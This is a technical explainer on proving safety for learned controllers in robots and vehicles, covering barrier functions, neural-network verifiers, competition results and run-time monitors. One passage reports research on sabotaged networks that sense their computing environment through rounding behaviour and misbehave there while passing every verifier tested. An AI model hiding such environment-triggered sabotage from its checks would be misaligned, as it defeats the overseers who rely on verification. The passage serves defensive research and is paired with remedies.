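In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) design the controller and the safe set together for linear systems. The safe set is an ellipsoid, and the control is proportional to the state. The state must stay inside the ellipsoid under every permitted disturbance. They express this requirement as a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software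 solves such problems efficiently and finds the largest ellipsoid that meets the constraints. The designer can add limits on motor force to the same program, which closes the gap that Kim describes. If the program has no solution, a different kind of controller or a differently shaped safe set might still work.

### Accepting a probability over a finite time

If the noise has no maximum size, the best available guarantee for a bounded region is an upper bound on the probability that the machine leaves it within a fixed time. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that over unlimited time the machine leaves with probability one, because a single disturbance large enough to force it out eventually occurs.

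The bound comes from Ville's inequality, which applies to any quantity that is never negative and never rises on average, called a nonnegative supermartingale. The inequality limits the chance that such a quantity will ever exceed a given level. For example, a gambler who starts with one pound, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding more than a hundred pounds.

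Cosner and colleagues require that the average value of $h$ after the next step be at least $\alpha h + \delta$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If $h$ never exceeds $M$ and $\delta$ is not negative, they prove that the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

$$1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\left(\alpha + \frac{\delta}{M}\right)^K.$$

Suppose the disturbance in the corridor is now Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and let $h = 1 - (y/0.3)^2$. Then $M = 1$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.722$. Starting from the centre, the bound is $1 - 0.972^K$, which is 25% for ten seconds and 94% for a hundred seconds.

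The true risk of touching a wall within 100 seconds is far smaller, about 1 in 50,000, because the offset settles to a standard deviation of about 0.058 m, which puts the walls more than five standard deviations away. The robot does eventually touch a wall, after about two months of continuous driving on average.

A different barrier function gives a much better bound. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a function $B$ that is small in safe states and at least 1 in unsafe ones. If $B$ starts at no more than $\eta$ and rises on average by no more than $\beta$ per step, the chance of leaving within $N$ steps is at most $\eta + \beta N$. For the corridor, take

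$$B = \frac{e^{120y^2}}{49{,}000}.$$

This exponential equals about 1 at the walls, starts at 1/49,000, and rises on average by at most 0.58/49,000 per step. The bound for 100 seconds is then 0.12% instead of 94%. The exponential works better because it gives much more weight to large offsets, which are very rare under Gaussian noise. Jang and Kim, in *Upper Bound on Escape Probability for Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, tighten bounds differently, by limiting the variance of $h$ as well as its average.

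Cosner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. They treated the difference between the robot's full dynamics and a simple model of its motion as random noise, and estimated that noise from 15 minutes of walking. They ran each of three controllers 50 times. With the one that allowed for noise, the robot still left the path sometimes, but less often and by a smaller distance than with the other two. The theorem assumes that the designer knows the noise distribution exactly, which 15 minutes of data cannot establish.

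Fochesato and colleagues give a second semidefinite program for unbounded noise. In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 30 degrees of upright and move no faster than 30 degrees per second. In 500 one-second runs, it stayed within both limits 91% of the time. This was a demonstration under strong noise, but it shows how far a finite-time guarantee can be from safety with probability one.

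### Justifying the limit, and exceeding it

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper on safety under unbounded noise, argues against assuming a limit on the disturbances, because engineers seldom know such a limit and assuming one makes a machine too cautious.

The paper adds that unbounded errors arise naturally from common ways of estimating a robot's position, such as Kalman filters, which model errors as Gaussian. But a Gaussian distribution is an assumption too. The two-month figure for the corridor depends on how often disturbances push the robot five standard deviations off course, and a few hours of data aren't enough to estimate that.

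The best support for a disturbance limit is physical. A floor has a steepest slope, a motor has a greatest torque, and an operator can ground a drone when the wind exceeds a stated speed. Field measurements can show whether such a limit is plausible, but the largest disturbance on record is a poor choice of limit because the record may not include the worst conditions, just as three hours of gentle traffic gave little evidence about emergency braking. The corridor proof works for any limit up to 0.15 m, but if the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, it exceeds that value about once every six minutes.

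A disturbance above the assumed limit removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a collision. While disturbances stay within an assumed limit of 0.1 m, the robot is never more than 0.2 m off centre. From that offset, a single disturbance of 0.2 m, twice the limit, takes it just to the edge of its clearance, and it then recovers. A disturbance of 0.25 m in the same direction would push it into the wall. If every disturbance can be 20% larger than assumed, the greatest offset also grows by 20%, to 0.24 m, which is still within the clearance. Fochesato and colleagues use the same scaling to enlarge their ellipsoid when the designer has underestimated the disturbances by a known amount. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) compares such worst-case enlargements with probability bounds and finds the probability bounds much less conservative.

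The corridor robot can detect a violation by subtracting half its previous offset from its current one to calculate the disturbance that just acted on it. It can do this only after the disturbance has moved it, so its fallback, such as stopping, must work from wherever it ends up.

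## Verifying the neural network and the code that runs it

The corridor proof was short because the robot's steering rule was one line of algebra. If a neural network does the steering, an engineer has to show that its output is safe in every state of a region. Let $N(x)$ be the network's action in state $x$, $f$ the machine's motion over one control step, and $W$ the set of disturbances that the designer allows. The network keeps the machine in a region $S$ for ever if

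$$f(x, N(x), w) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } w \in W.$$

If $S$ contains no unsafe state, the machine is surely safe at every control step, though not necessarily between steps. Programs called verifiers check such conditions by calculating with whole ranges of states at once, because $S$ contains infinitely many states and they can't all be tested one at a time.

### A controller with two neurons

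Suppose the corridor robot, with 0.3 m of clearance on each side and disturbances $w$ of up to 0.1 m per step, has a network of two neurons. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, a common design called a ReLU. If $y$ is the robot's offset from the centre line, then

$$a = \max(0,\, y - 0.1), \quad b = \max(0,\, -y - 0.1), \quad y_{\text{next}} = y - a + b + w.$$

The robot drives straight on when it is within 10 cm of the centre line, and steers back to 10 cm when it is further out. The engineer wants to prove that if the robot's offset from the line is at most 20 cm, the next one will always be at most 20 cm too.

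The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of each quantity separately. For offsets between −0.2 and 0.2, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1. The next offset is therefore at most $0.2 - 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4$ m, which is beyond the wall. The bound is valid but far too cautious, because it combines $y = 0.2$ with $b = 0.1$, although $b$ reaches 0.1 only when $y = -0.2$.

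A verifier can keep track of this connection by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Over the whole range, $a$ is at least $0.75(y - 0.1)$ and $b$ is at most $0.05 - 0.25y$. With these substituted, the terms in $y$ cancel:

$$y_{\text{next}} \le 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.225.$$

This rules out a collision at the next step, but it is 2.5 cm more than the proof allows.

Branch and bound removes the excess by splitting the range. If the verifier splits it where the neurons switch on, the network is exactly a straight line in each piece:

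| Offset now (m) | Neuron switched on | Next offset | Range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to −0.1 | $b$ | $-0.1 + w$ | −0.2 to 0 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | neither | $y + w$ | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | $a$ | $0.1 + w$ | 0 to 0.2 |

No range goes beyond 0.2 m, so the proof is complete. If one did, the verifier would split that piece again or search it for a state that breaks the requirement.

Splitting becomes expensive in large networks, because $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Developers therefore try to tighten the bounds so that a few splits are enough. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes of the lines automatically and works on many pieces at once on a graphics card. (The slope of 0.75 above is the best one for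 that bound.)

### Following the loop over time

Engineers often have no candidate for $S$. They can instead use closed-loop reachability, which encloses the reachable set one step at a time with the network in the loop. Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, including any states the machine can't reach, so the error can grow with the horizon.

Interval bounds fail quickly on the two-neuron robot. If the robot starts on the centre line, they correctly put its offset at no more than 0.1 m after one step and 0.2 m after two. The bound then doubles at every step and exceeds 50 m by the tenth step, although the true limit remains 0.2 m. Straight-line bounds settle at about 0.24 m, which is enough to prove that the robot never reaches a wall. A small gain in precision at each step can therefore determine whether a long proof succeeds.

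Splitting the set of initial states into smaller sets also tightens the bounds, but the number of sets multiplies with each state variable. Dividing the range of each of 12 variables into four parts gives almost 17 million sets.

### From ACAS Xu to the tools of 2026

The best-known test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In a research prototype, 45 small networks replaced the system's large table of advice. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five inputs that describe the encounter, and scores five possible turn advisories. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the standard set of 186 cases. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per case.

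These cases concern the output of one network over a region of inputs, such as whether it ever gives a certain advisory when the other aircraft is far away. Passing them doesn't prove that two aircraft will stay apart. A closed-loop version called VerticalCAS comes closer to proving that. In it, nine networks advise a pilot once a second on how fast to climb or descend, and the other aircraft must never be within 100 feet vertically during the next ten seconds.

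*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a friendly competition on such closed-loop problems. Two tools analysed VerticalCAS with a pilot who always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. They proved safety for one of four initial climb rates and found violations for the other three, taking less than 0.3 seconds each time. With a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, two of the four were safe. A proof for one fixed habit doesn't establish the full requirement, which covers every sequence of choices a pilot could make.

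Four tools attempted the competition's 12 problems. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no machine had more than 12 state variables. Three of the tools kept to the intended setting, in which the network updates its action at fixed intervals. Their results varied widely on the same problem:

| Problem | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
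| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | Unknown | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 14 min |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the set of initial states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after the team made the initial range of each of six variables 100 times narrower. On the docking problem, CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably even though simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this growth to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

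CORA returned "unknown" in 2 of its 23 listed cases, CROWN-Reach in 1 of 22 and JuliaReach in 2 of 17. These shares understate how often the tools fall short, because the lists leave out some problems that a tool couldn't handle, and CORA proved one case only for a smaller set of initial states. The time horizons are also short, at most 40 seconds.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 cases on 553 networks. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its cases test whether small changes to the pixels, sometimes to a single pixel, can change its answer. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since a controller has to be safe over a whole region of states. A proof about pixels also doesn't show that a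 camera system recognises a real pedestrian.

Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One set of 60 cases contains deliberately hidden violations, so a tool that reports a proof for any of them is probably faulty. Some positive answers aren't proofs even when the software works as intended. SobolBox, for instance, relies on sampling, and its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". A reviewer therefore needs to know which tool produced a positive answer, and in which mode.

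### Repairing a controller that fails

A controller that fails a safety proof may or may not be dangerous. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to find a small set of the controller's decisions to change. Retraining changes the whole controller and can introduce new failures. Blocking only the last action before a violation is often too late, because a car may already be going too fast to stop.

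Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the states into boxes, called cells, and assign one action to each. The team trains them by gradient descent, like other networks, but the finished controller is an exact Boolean circuit. The verifier doesn't have to bound any neurons, only the machine's motion. The repair has four steps:

1. Extend the reachable set one step at a time until part of it might enter an unsafe state.
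2. Go to the states just before that point and look for another action that avoids the danger.
3. If there is none, go back one more step and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, with as little change to the original controller as possible, and resume the reachability calculation.

As it runs, the program records states from which no available action can avoid harm, much as the safe-set procedure removes states from a finite model. It returns a controller certified for a fixed number of steps, a controller certified for all future steps because the reachable set has stopped growing, or "unknown".

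"Unknown" means that the program found no repair using the actions it tried and the sets it computed. A safe repair may still exist, and the original controller may already be safe. Kresse and colleagues prove that if the program tries every action and has enough time to combine the repairs, it finds a repair whenever its enclosures are tight enough to certify one.

In the cruise-control test, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them as safe with no time limit, in 19 seconds on average. The team specified only that a collision is unsafe, and ReachECO tried only full braking as an alternative. When the team also supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the time fell to 2 seconds. Because the car in front never brakes in this model, the certificate doesn't cover the case the RSS gap is meant for,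 in which that car stops suddenly.

The team also trained three controllers for spacecraft docking and certified them from a larger initial region than the competition's to the docking point. The proofs covered more than 850 time steps and took between 15 and 65 minutes to compute. Before repair, the worst controller was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from that region. ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another controller needed changes to five cells, and the third needed none. The competition's network remains unverified, so this result shows the advantage of designing a controller for verification.

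In the third test, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no crashes in 1,000 runs, which shows only, with 95% confidence, that its crash rate is below about 0.3%. The verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Some of the changed cells lie where the simulated runs almost never went, so the danger there may have been real but rare, or the enclosures may have been too coarse.

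All three machines have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main challenge. The guarantee also depends on sets that enclose the machine's motion between control steps. The team derived these sets separately for each machine, so a reviewer would have to check each one.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. Double precision gets both right but has the same problem with larger numbers, such as $2^{53}$. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel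 hardware, the order can also change from run to run.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited floating-point errors to find altered images that a network misclassified, even though a verifier had declared the network robust to changes of that size.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further by building networks that detect the environment they are running in. They added neurons to a network that recognises handwritten digits. These neurons calculate sums like the ones above, and a particular rounding result makes the network give wrong answers. On one graphics card, with the same software, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them singly. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed both the sabotage that depended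 on numerical precision and the version that depended on the rarest order of addition, though the second didn't activate in any of the eight environments tested.

These networks were sabotaged, but in an ordinary network the rounding differences are usually tiny, and a proof with some margin still holds despite them. The two-neuron proof has no margin as it stands, because its bound is exactly 0.2 m. But if errors shift the steering by at most $e$, the robot's offset stays within $0.2 + e$, so it can tolerate any error below 10 cm.

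The same reasoning applies to quantisation, in which engineers replace a network's numbers with small integers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If the robot's steering command has 256 levels across a range of 0.4 m, rounding to the nearest level adds an error of less than 1 mm. Quantising the weights inside a large network can change its output by much more, so the engineer needs either a bound on that change or a proof for the quantised network itself.

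Rounding has also affected the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the requirement only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the specification exactly, and recalculated the outputs with one fixed version of a standard program. They acknowledge that the result for a case extremely close to the boundary can still depend on the implementation.

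### Timing and compiler faults

A closed-loop proof assumes that each action arrives on time. If the corridor robot is 0.2 m off centre and misses one steering update, a disturbance of 0.1 m takes it to the edge of its clearance. If it misses two in a row, it can hit the wall.

How often a network updates its command can determine whether a system is found safe, even without a fault. Three tools in Sasaki and colleagues' report proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its required range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, treated the network as reacting continuously and found a violation. Faster updates are therefore not always safer, and a proof for one update rate doesn't carry over to another.

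To support the timing assumption, engineers need an upper limit on how long the program can take, including delays from other programs on the same computer. Measuring many runs gives only the longest time seen so far. Static analysis can calculate a true upper limit for simple processors, but this is much harder on a graphics card, where many tasks compete for memory.

The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce further differences. Some settings let it reorder sums or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. A faulty compiler can also produce instructions that don't match the source code. A proof about the network file doesn't cover either problem.

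### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is sound arithmetic, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors can't produce a false proof. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does this on ordinary processors, but its developers don't claim that it does so on the graphics cards they use for large networks.

Sound arithmetic alone still bounds only the ideal network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. This requires the deployed computer to add numbers in a fixed order, which can slow parallel computation. If the order can vary, the verifier must account for the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find.

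Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, avoids the ordering problem because integer sums are the same in any order, provided that none overflows. It is less precise, however, and overflow must be ruled out. With Boolean circuits like those of Kresse and colleagues, the verified circuit itself can be built directly in hardware. Their repairs are also circuits, which add about 200 lookup tables for cruise control and up to 6,400 for docking.

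A proof-producing verifier guards against its own bugs by outputting a proof that a much smaller program can check step by step. This has become more useful now that AI writes verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was mostly written by the coding tool Claude Code over two months. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou. On collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, with little extra computing time. The checker confirms only the reasoning about the ideal network, so the rounding problem remains.

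CompCert, a verified C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Its compiled programs usually run somewhat slower than those from compilers that optimise more aggressively. The proof doesn't cover whether the C code computes the same function as the verified network, so someone must show that separately. CompCert also doesn't produce code for graphics cards.

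Several of these remedies are used outside laboratories, mostly for conventional software. Fixed-point arithmetic is routine in embedded controllers, and aircraft makers use static analysis to calculate upper limits on running times. The engine maker MTU has used CompCert for the control software of emergency generators at nuclear power plants. Proof-producing verification of neural networks is still a research technique. Companies have contributed to the verification competition mainly by supplying test cases, such as Collins Aerospace's networks for predicting how long an aircraft component will last. For a robot or car today, verifying a small monitor that can override the network is usually more practical than verifying the network itself.

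## Enforcing safety at run time in robots and vehicles

In the Simplex architecture, an unverified policy proposes an action, a small verified monitor checks it, and a simple backup controller takes over if the check fails.

A shield computed from a finite model does the same job, but an engineer has to work out its safe set in advance. A monitor can instead check one plan at a time. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue for this approach in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* because every traffic situation is different, and there are too many for engineers to verify beforehand. Their framework verifies each planned trajectory while the car is driving.

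### One control cycle

Suppose the courier robot decides ten times a second and is rolling towards the top stair at 1 m/s. Its backup is to brake at 2 m/s², which stops it in 25 cm. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor predicts where the action will take the robot.
3. The monitor checks that the robot will stay clear of the edge during the action, and that it can still stop in time afterwards.
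4. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the action and stores the new braking plan. If not, it follows the braking plan it already has.

At 40 cm from the edge, the policy proposes to keep going. This would take the robot to 30 cm, where it could still stop in time, so the monitor allows the action. At 30 cm, the policy again proposes to keep going. Moving to 20 cm would do no harm, but from there the robot could no longer stop before the edge. The monitor therefore rejects the action, and the robot brakes and stops 5 cm from the edge.

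When people are nearby, the monitor calculates the reachable sets of both the robot, allowing for errors in its motion, and each person, allowing for any movement up to an assumed top speed. The check succeeds if these sets do not overlap before the robot has stopped.

The safety calculation takes time, so it has to finish before the motion it covers begins. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) use each cycle to prepare and check the plan for the next one. A check that doesn't finish in time has to count as failed.

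### Why the machine stays safe

The proof uses induction over the cycles to show that the machine starts every cycle with a stored plan that will keep it safe for ever. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* gives this proof for cars.

The claim holds at the start if the machine is stationary somewhere it can safely stay, because its plan is to stay there. Suppose the claim holds at the start of some cycle. If the proposed action passes the check, the machine completes the cycle safely and ends it with a new safe plan. If the action fails, the machine follows its stored plan for one cycle, and the rest of that plan is still safe. In both cases the claim holds at the start of the next cycle, so by induction it holds at the start of every cycle.

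The monitor does not have to recheck the stored plan when other people move, because the original check allowed for everything they could do within the model.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies this argument to road users hidden from view. It assumes that the vehicle starts in a safe state and that the calculated reachable sets are exact or too large. The machine must also follow its plans to within a known error, and every plan must end in a state that is safe forever. If all four conditions hold, the machine is surely safe.

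The set of final states can be very small, and the states can be as simple as standing still, because the monitor confirms in every cycle that the backup controller will reach one. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with methods that keep a robot inside a large precomputed safe set. Engineers generally cannot calculate such a set exactly for a robot with complicated motion. An approximation can lose the guarantee even if it contains no unsafe state, because it may leave out the only safe states that the robot could move to from those that remain. With a backup controller, however, each check may require a long simulation, and a policy that ignores safety may trigger the backup often.

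### A test car with an emergency plan

Pek and Althoff installed such a monitor in a BMW 7-series. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The monitor calculates every place they could legally be, and finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can still avoid them all. It then attaches a five-second emergency trajectory from that point. The car brakes if that is enough, and otherwise swerves into another lane. The emergency trajectory must end with a large enough gap to the vehicle ahead for the car to remain safe afterwards.

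The team ran 127 driving experiments. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swung the BMW from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without the planner reacting, and the monitor stopped it just in front of the obstacle. In others, the BMW swerved to avoid a foam pedestrian or a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked. The checks in these three scenarios took between 13 and 26 ms. The BMW stayed safe in every experiment, but the obstacles were dummies or simulations, and the researchers timed the pedestrian's entry so that the BMW would have to swerve.

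To find out how often the monitor would intervene in real traffic, Pek and Althoff applied it to recordings of a human driver on a 17 km route into Munich. Predicting the other road users and planning the emergency trajectory took 36 ms on average. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%), or about four a minute. The researchers examined each failure, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

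| Why the check failed | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Optimisation software found no trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped road | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. An automated planner's failure rate could be much higher or lower than this driver's, because it depends on the planner's proposals as well as on the monitor.

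The proof shows that the car will not cause a collision if other road users obey the traffic rules. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this legal safety. They tested their method on critical situations recorded in city traffic, and the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles to allow for the car's errors in following its trajectory, but they do not develop the idea.

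### What caution costs a robot arm

Thumm and Althoff simulated a robot arm that learned to reach targets at a table where a person was working. The policy chose a new movement five times a second. A monitor ran 250 times a second, taking 0.5 ms per check on average, and made sure the arm would be at rest before the person could touch it.

With the monitor, the arm had no dangerous collisions, while about 20% of training episodes without it ended in one. Both versions reached their target in about 65% of episodes by the end of training. With the monitor, about 25% of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way, and in about 10% the person walked into the stationary arm. In a second experiment, where the shortest route led through the person, only the monitored arm learned to go around. Without the monitor, collisions kept ending episodes early.

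Stopping before every contact hinders a robot's work far more when it shares a workspace closely with a person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows contact too weak to injure. Its monitor, SARA shield, determines whether the arm could trap a body part against a table or between two of its own links. The arm may carry only 0.02 joules of energy on contact if a sharp-edged tool could trap a hand, but up to 0.375 joules if the hand would be free to move away.

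On a real arm with a user working beside it, SARA shield let the robot complete 93.7% of the movement it would have made without a monitor. A monitor that stopped the arm before any contact allowed 55.9%. The researchers also simulated a simpler rule, which stops the arm whenever any part of a person is within 1.17 m of its base, and this allowed 6.8%. SARA shield's checks took 0.41 ms on average, a small part of the real controller's cycle of about 6 ms. The study doesn't report how often the monitor intervened.

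The team checked the contact limits by measuring 100 impacts with a certified device, using different tools and simulated body parts, and another 150 with a pendulum. None exceeded its limit. In the force tests, the researchers entered the position of the imaginary person by hand, so the results support the contact model but do not show whether the system can find a real person.

The proof assumes that the person does not deliberately move into a harmful contact, and that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s in the earlier study, citing the same safety standard. If an arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could travel 12 cm farther in that time at the higher speed, so a reviewer should ask which figure applies to the robot.

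### Switching at the last moment

Fighter aircraft have used automatic backups in service since 2014. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can take over from the pilot much as the Simplex architecture can take over from a policy. It compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a profile of the terrain. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

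One test programme carried out more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These are the best field results for any backup of this kind. The counts of saves don't give an intervention rate, because they leave out flight hours and unnecessary recoveries.

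The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, which is very useful protection but far from a probability-one guarantee. The pilot can also end a recovery at any time, so the backup may not finish.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This ranking makes sense if nuisance warnings would lead pilots to switch the system off. It also means that the system must wait until very late to act. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in its first save, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack dive a fraction of a second before impact.

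Pek and Althoff also have their monitor switch to the backup as late as possible, because designers usually prefer late intervention. Late switching is safe if the model allows for the backup's worst performance. If the courier robot's worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it needs 33 cm to stop, so braking 30 cm from the edge takes it over. If the monitor's model had used 1.5 m/s², the monitor would have rejected the previous proposal, and the robot would have braked at 40 cm and stopped about 7 cm from the edge.

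### Slow checks and missing answers

Kumar and colleagues built a supervisor for learned arm movements. For fixed obstacles, it looks up safe actions in a table computed in advance. If the learned action might take the arm out of the safe set, the supervisor picks the permitted action that best keeps the arm close to its intended path. In simulation it made these decisions ten times a second, which is slower than SARA shield.

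Moving obstacles require new calculations while the arm is working. On a real arm, the supervisor chose an action every 200 ms and requested an updated plan every 400 ms. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in 400 ms, so the proof assumes that the surroundings do not change faster than the updates. The arm recovered when people pushed it and stopped within 10 mm of its goal, but the moving obstacle was virtual. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the supervisor overrode the learned motion.

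A more serious weakness is that the online supervisor may apply the learned action unchecked when it finds no safe plan. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds in that case. The induction requires the supervisor to follow the last plan that passed the check instead. A reviewer should find out what a machine does when its monitor returns no answer, because that response matters most in the situations that are hardest to calculate.

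In traffic, the calculation time varies with the number of road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore run a quick, coarse check first and refine it if time remains. The coarse check overestimates the area other road users could occupy, so its result is still valid if time runs out, though the car may brake unnecessarily.

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) argues that real-time checks are still infeasible in complex traffic and that more conservative methods make cars too cautious. The BMW results are evidence against such a broad claim, although they come from one route. The paper proposes approximating the reachable sets quickly with a neural network. This would preserve the guarantee only if there were a proven limit on the network's error, because an approximate set could leave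 out a place that a pedestrian can reach.

Average times can also hide dangerous delays. Thumm and colleagues compared SARA shield with an older method, in a version they had not optimised for speed. Its checks averaged 1 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms, so at least one must have taken more than 25 ms, which is over four cycles of the real arm's controller.

The policy can be slow without making the machine unsafe, because the machine always has a stored plan. This is useful for large learned models. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, report that models which turn images and instructions into actions can have sudden delays, and that some policies update only once or twice a second. A busy policy can also delay the monitor if they share a processor, so the monitor needs its own processor or a guaranteed share of computing time.

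### When standing still is the hazard

For most robots and cars, the backup ends with the machine at rest, and the proof assumes that it can safely stay there. This assumption has failed twice for Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. In December 2025, a citywide power cut left them stranded. On July 4, 2026, fireworks drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront, and Waymo cars got stuck in the gridlock. They blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people trying to leave, according to the news site News Anyway. Four days later, NHTSA sent driverless-car developers a letter that described vehicles blocking ambulances and firefighters.

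A stationary car meets a requirement never to cause a collision, so a monitor that enforces only that requirement would allow all these stops. The stops cause harm because people and other vehicles cannot get past. It is unclear whether a backup manoeuvre stopped the cars or the traffic left them nowhere to go, so we cannot conclude that a monitor malfunctioned. Still, the incidents show that whether "at rest" is a safe final state depends on where the car stops and for how long.

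They also show a limit of proofs about a single car. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but a power cut affects a whole fleet at once. If every car responds by stopping, together they can block a street, even though each followed a plan that its own monitor approved.

Pek and Althoff give a standstill "in dedicated areas" as an example of a safe final state. Requiring every emergency plan to end in such an area would keep cars from stopping in live lanes, but would make the plans much harder to verify. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² stops within about 24 m and 3.5 seconds. If the nearest free space at the kerb is 200 m away, driving there at 5 m/s takes 40 seconds, during which another vehicle at 50 km/h could travel more than 500 m. The reachable sets of the other vehicles would fill the street, so the monitor could hardly ever confirm that the route would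 stay clear.

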